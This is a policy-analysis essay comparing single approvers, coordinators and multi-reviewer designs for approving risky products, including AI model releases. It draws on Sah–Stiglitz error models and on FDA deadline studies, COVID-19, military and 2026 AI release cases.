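Suppose that in the invented case of the respiratory test, a pediatrician objects on the ninth day that the company studied hardly any children.

In an all-in-one office, the same people test the product, recommend whether to approve it, make the decision and monitor the product afterward. The pediatrician works for the director, who can tell her to drop a concern, and the parliamentary committee may never learn that she raised it. Nobody has to wait for another office, but the office records little of its internal disagreement. AI companies come close to this arrangement when they release their own models, although OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's Trust partly separate the people who decide from the people who question them.

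A named approver hears several recommenders and then decides alone. When the pediatrician, who is outside the director's chain of command, objects in writing, the director can restrict the test to adults or approve it despite her objection, and the committee can later ask him why. If another recommender is late, he can go ahead without that advice and explain that decision too. NIST's authorizing official works this way, as does the FDA official who signs an emergency authorization.

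A coordinator without a veto tracks pending requests and follows up with late offices, but cannot approve or refuse anything. If the pediatric office has a veto, the test waits until that office agrees, whatever the coordinator does. Owen West's office for autonomous warfare has roughly this role in weapons approvals. It can push a project along but cannot sign for the three officials who review it. A committee could ask a coordinator to explain the schedule but not the decision, because she did not make it.

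Only the named approver is clearly an accountable approver. An all-in-one office may have a head who could answer for its decisions, but those holding him to account would have little independent evidence to question him with. Politicians can also announce a coordinator in terms that suggest he has the power to approve. It is unclear from the public documents whether Jay Clayton is a coordinator or an approver.

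### Approval by one reviewer, by both or by either

Adding reviewers changes how many mistakes are made and whether they are wrong approvals or wrong rejections. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, modeled this for whole economies and large organizations. In the working-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) assume two reviewers who judge projects independently and make the same proportion of errors. In what they call a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a project. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project, and a project that one rejects goes to the other.

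If each of two reviewers independently accepts a project with probability *p*, both accept it with probability *p*², and at least one accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*². The second probability is larger whenever *p* is between 0 and 1. A polyarchy, where one acceptance is enough, therefore accepts more good projects than a hierarchy, where both reviewers must accept, but also more bad ones.

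Suppose 90 of 100 AI systems are safe, and each reviewer independently passes 90 percent of the safe systems and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. On average, a single reviewer releases 81 safe systems and 2 unsafe ones. Two reviewers who must both agree release 72.9 safe systems and 0.4 unsafe ones. If approval from either reviewer is enough, they release 89.1 safe systems and 3.6 unsafe ones.

Requiring approval from both reviewers prevents 1.6 more unsafe releases than using one reviewer, but blocks 8.1 more safe systems. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is more than about 5 times (8.1/1.6) as harmful as blocking a safe system. In the table, a safe release is a gain of one unit and an unsafe release is a loss of either 3 or 10 units.

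| Who has to approve | Safe systems released (of 90) | Unsafe systems released (of 10) | Net value if an unsafe release costs 3 | Net value if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 2 | 75 | 61 |
| Both of two | 72.9 | 0.4 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
| Either of two | 89.1 | 3.6 | 78.3 | 53.1 |
| Any one of three | 89.9 | 4.9 | 75.3 | 41.1 |
| A majority of three | 87.5 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 77.1 |

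A single reviewer is not best in either of the last two columns, whatever numbers are chosen. Since *p* is halfway between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², one reviewer always performs midway between "both" and "either". When unsafe releases are harmful enough, "both" is best, and otherwise "either" is. The case for a single approver therefore has to rest on things the model omits, such as the cost of a second review, the time it takes, and whether anyone can be questioned afterwards.

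A majority vote of three reviewers does better than one reviewer on both kinds of error, because two reviewers have to make the same mistake before the group makes it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) observe in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that people are often reluctant to leave important questions to one individual, but that committees take many working hours. The FDA's voucher council also voted by majority, but nobody could say for certain whose decision the vote was. A named approver who hears three independent recommenders and usually follows the majority gets most of the committee's accuracy and still has to sign the decision. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same model, concludes that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually worse than the best available organization.

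The value of a second reviewer also depends on how many of the candidate systems are safe. If only 50 of the 100 are safe, requiring both reviewers to approve prevents 8 unsafe releases and blocks 4.5 more safe systems, so it is worthwhile even if blocking a safe system does somewhat more harm than releasing an unsafe one. If 99 are safe, it is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does at least about 56 times as much harm as a blocked safe system. Emergencies tend to attract rushed and speculative products, such as the early treatments for COVID-19, so an emergency may be a bad time to drop the second reviewer.

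Real reviewers also adjust to each other. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the file may read it less carefully, while one who works alone may demand more evidence. To account for this, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards later in their paper. The figures above assume fixed standards, so they probably overstate the benefit of a second check.

### Shared blind spots

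The model's most fragile assumption is that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose one of the 10 unsafe systems has a flaw that no existing test can find, so every reviewer passes it. If each reviewer still passes 20 percent of the unsafe systems overall, each passes one of the other nine on average. Requiring both reviewers to approve then releases about 1.1 unsafe systems instead of 0.4, and it still blocks 8.1 more safe systems than a single reviewer would. The second reviewer is therefore worth having only if releasing an unsafe system does at least 9 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, up from about 5 times when mistakes are independent.

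If two reviewers read the same file, trust the same figures and always agree, the second approval only adds delay. The FAA and Boeing's representatives were nominally two layers of review, but the FAA depended on Boeing for its information. OpenAI's chief executive and its Safety Advisory Group both work from the Capabilities Report that OpenAI's staff write. A second reviewer who runs new tests or can talk to the engineers is much more useful than one who only reads the first reviewer's report.

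Reviewers can also face pressure from the same source. If a minister persuades one reviewer to pass 80 percent of unsafe systems instead of 20 percent, that reviewer alone would release 8 out of 10. Adding a second reviewer whom the minister cannot reach would reduce that to 1.6, but if the minister persuades both, they would release 6.4.

### Any of several offices may say yes

If any one of several offices can waive a rule, a sponsor needs only one of them to agree, even if each office is strict. With ten such offices, each wrongly approving 20 percent of unsafe systems, a sponsor who could keep asking would get a waiver for an unsafe system about 89 percent of the time. Officials rarely design such an arrangement. It arises when a new office with waiver powers joins an old one, which is why it matters whether the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can set aside a review that the deputy secretary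 can already waive.

Asking officials in turn until one signs can also create an "either" system. According to the Associated Press, two senior FDA officials declined to approve drugs under the voucher program before a third took on the job. If officials with the example's error rates judge an unsafe drug in turn, and one signature is enough, there is a 49 percent chance that one of the first three will sign. A named approver is a check only if a refusal is final, or at least goes to someone who must answer the objection.

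The AI industry is the largest example. Each company may have a single approver, but a dangerous capability becomes available as soon as one company releases it. If five developers independently reach the same capability and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 67 percent. Better procedures at one company reduce that only slightly. Letting a government veto any release comes closer to requiring approval from both the company and the government, which adds delay and blocks more products.

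The opposite design, which requires every office to agree, causes delays that the model ignores. If three offices work on a request at the same time and each has an 80 percent chance of answering within 30 days, the chance that all three answer in time is 51 percent. A named approver who may decide without waiting for late recommendations avoids most of this delay, whereas a coordinator can reduce it only by getting each office to answer sooner.

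### Deadlines and drug safety

The other common remedy for delay is a deadline. Drug approval provides the best evidence on deadlines, because the FDA has been the sole approver throughout and researchers can follow each drug for years after approval.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees, and in return the FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline for standard drugs was originally 12 months and became 10 months after 1997, while the deadline for priority drugs is six months. A drug stays off the market if its review runs late, but the FDA could lose money that pays for its reviewers if it missed too many deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

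In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had more safety problems later. They originally found that 14 percent of these drugs, and 3 percent of the others, were withdrawn or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and they published a correction in July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had omitted four or five warnings, and said many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

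The corrected gap is threefold, down from almost fivefold in the original. It is also based on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful of warnings could change it a good deal.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the law took effect, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1993. For standard drugs the peak appeared at 12 months and then moved to 10 when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

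They then took 337 drugs approved from 1993 onwards and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 5.42, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

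Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm comes from the last weeks of a review, when staff settle the label and its warnings. In 2003, FDA employees told the Health Department's inspector general that they rushed this work. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, like the one that discussed the Pfizer vaccine in public.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 data set contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they fixed both. Nardinelli knew the records well because he had already responded to the 2008 study, but as an FDA economist he worked for the agency under criticism.

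Downing and colleagues reached a result closer to Carpenter's in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications over a median of almost 12 years after approval. According to Healio (2017), 23.6 percent of the products had won approval near a deadline. The rate of safety events was 1.9 times as high for these products as for the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05). The two groups studied overlapping years, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

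Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, so a fast review is not dangerous in itself. One explanation is that reviewers finish easy applications early and struggle with hard ones until the deadline. If so, approval near the deadline may reflect a difficult drug as much as a rushed decision. The studies adjust for priority status and type of drug, but none can measure how difficult reviewers found each application.

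Brennan (2017), in *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds*, reports that drugs approved through the FDA's expedited routes had a 38 percent higher rate of safety-related label changes than other drugs. Expedited drugs often treat serious diseases and reach patients after smaller trials, so some of the extra changes are expected as more is learned from their use.

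### Rushing without a deadline

Reviewers also rush without an official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that 18.64 percent of the drug approvals they collected from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rise at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. The FDA reports its output by budget year, which ends in September, so a formal target would not produce a surge in December. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before these dates.

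Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including more deaths, even after adjustment for the disease and year. The researchers found no sign that the December drugs were more complex or that companies timed their applications to get an easier review. They estimate 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year, but call this a rough calculation and say they cannot tell whether the public is worse off overall. The data do not show how many patients the drugs helped, and if regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval may be closer to the right decision.

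The bunching of approvals is well established, and the link to later harm is probable but smaller and less certain than the first study suggested. Having one approver did not prevent the bunching. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everybody can see a missed deadline at once, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An approver who is accountable mainly for speed therefore has every reason to focus on avoiding missed deadlines.

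Under the American AI Security Act, a model could be released even if its review was unfinished, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. A reviewer with doubts on day 58 would have to issue recommendations quickly or lose the chance. This might lead to hasty restrictions, while the FDA's deadlines may have led to hasty approvals. The drug studies can't show whether this would happen, because they cover only the FDA's default. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank," in which some products approved in a busy period get a further review before the final go-ahead. This could work under either default.

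### The cases side by side

The decisions below come from the earlier sections. "Time taken" is measured from different starting events, so the figures are useful for distinguishing decisions that took days from those that took years, but not for ranking two that took weeks.

| Decision | Recommender | Approver | Time taken | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | FDA staff, at the request of another Health Department office | The FDA's chief scientist | A few days from the declaration | The FDA revoked it within three months |
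| Pfizer vaccine, 2020 | FDA career staff and an outside committee | The FDA's chief scientist | 21 days from the request | Reported threats made a sound decision look forced |
| Laboratories' own COVID-19 tests, 2020 | Nobody for the system as a whole | The FDA, one laboratory at a time | 25 days until the policy changed | Laboratories with working tests had to wait |
| Hejlik's request for MRAPs, 2005 | A Marine Corps working group | A council of generals | No decision in the 628 days before a specialist closed the file | Nobody had to decide |
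| The MRAP program, 2007 | Commanders in Iraq | Secretary Gates | Under five months after he took office | Rollovers, and large orders before testing ended |
| Autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2019 | The military service that wanted the weapon | Three senior officials, twice | No review in over six years | Nobody knows whether the rule stopped bad weapons or useful ones |
| FDA priority vouchers, 2025 to 2026 | The review team and a council | Disputed | 102 days on average for the first seven approvals | Two officials reportedly declined to sign |
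| The Boeing 737 MAX, 2012 to 2017 | Boeing's authorized representatives | The FAA | About five years | Warnings never reached the approver |
| Fable 5 offline, 2026 | Amazon's warning and an unpublished government assessment | Secretary Lutnick, at the president's direction | About a day | No published evidence or criteria, and no real appeal |
| Fable 5 restored, 2026 | CAISI and the NSA | Lutnick, with unnamed agency heads | 18 days | No record that anyone accepted the remaining risk |
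| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Unknown | Unnamed officials | 12 days | Nobody to question about the decision |

### Whether one approver is faster

The table appears to support the claim about delay. Decisions with one powerful signatory, such as the Pfizer authorization, Gates's order and the first Fable letter, took between a day and a few months. The two processes that required a group, the Marine Corps council and the triple signature for autonomous weapons, produced nothing for years.

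The COVID-19 laboratory tests of February 2020 are the clearest evidence against the claim that a single approver reduces delay. The FDA held them up until it let certified laboratories decide for themselves when to begin testing. Relaxing approval also let through bad tests, as the Sah and Stiglitz model predicts. In March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without an authorization. Many were unreliable, and in May the agency told the makers to apply for one.

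The 2026 cases do not support having a named approver either. Unnamed officials allowed GPT-5.6's release after 12 days, while Fable's return, under Lutnick's signature, took 18. The six-day difference is weak evidence, though, because the problems differed and OpenAI cooperated from the start.

Attention may explain the pattern better than the number of approvers. A president, a secretary or the newspapers were watching almost every fast decision in the table, while hardly anyone outside the Marine Corps was watching Hejlik's request. Powerful officials may take personal charge of matters that are already urgent. Requiring someone to make a decision also helps, and the Marine Corps' 2008 reform created that duty without reducing the number of people involved.

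A single approver can also cause delay. If one official must sign every approval and can examine only four models a month, a fifth model has to wait until the next month. Delegating smaller risks to more junior officials, as the Pentagon's safety standard does, shortens the wait while still requiring an official to sign each decision.

### Whether one approver improvises less

Naming an approver settles who decides, but ad hoc risk-taking also comes from a lack of published criteria. When Lutnick signed the letter about Fable, everybody knew whom to question, but no public rule would have let companies predict what would make him sign. With GPT-5.6, outsiders knew neither the rule nor the official.

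A named approver can make risk-taking more orderly without reducing it. The Pfizer authorization had a published standard and a settled decision-maker. The FDA official who authorized hydroxychloroquine also acted under a published statute and a settled delegation, so that decision was not strictly ad hoc, but it was still a poor one, made while the president was promoting the drug.

That case also shows how little protection one official has against pressure from above, compared with the EU's committee of experts. A more general argument against a single approver comes from *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which found that managers' quality varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized, because each decision-maker has more influence on the choices. The model concerns appointments, not approvals,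 but the reasoning seems to carry over. A system with one approver is likely to be very good under a good approver and very bad under a bad one, and its designers cannot know who will hold the job in ten years.

However, signing can make people careful, as the two reported refusals in the voucher program suggest. Having separate recommenders also lets others see when an approver overrules them. *Special FDA designations for drug development* notes that the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in 2021 although its outside advisers had not recommended it. Three of the advisers resigned in protest, committees of Congress investigated, and the manufacturer stopped selling the drug in 2024. The arrangement did not prevent a disputed approval, but because the advisers had given their opinion in public, Congress knew from the first day which decision to ask about. Outsiders do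 not know which of OpenAI's release decisions to ask about.

### How far a few cases can go

Eleven decisions are too few to separate the effect of a single approver from the other differences between them. Most are also well known because something went wrong. Committees must have approved some urgent requests sensibly in a week, but nobody investigates those. All eleven decisions are American, and three come from the first year of one pandemic.

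Single approvers may also look faster because of the cases they get. Governments put one senior person in charge when a matter is already important, so those cases come with money, staff and political support. Gates had all three, and Hejlik's request had none.

Judging approvers by results is unfair to some of them. The lone reviewer in the example has a lower error rate than most agencies, but still releases 2 unsafe systems in every 100 he examines. One bad outcome therefore does not show that the approver was careless or that the procedure was wrong, and one good outcome is even weaker evidence that the approver was careful or the procedure sound.

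Better evidence would compare similar cases in the same organization before and after it changed who decides. The drug studies come closest, because researchers could see approvals shift when the deadline changed, but they test deadlines, not the number of approvers. The Pentagon's 2012 reform of urgent requests might have provided such a test, but records of the earlier system are too poor to show how many projects would have arrived on time without the reform.
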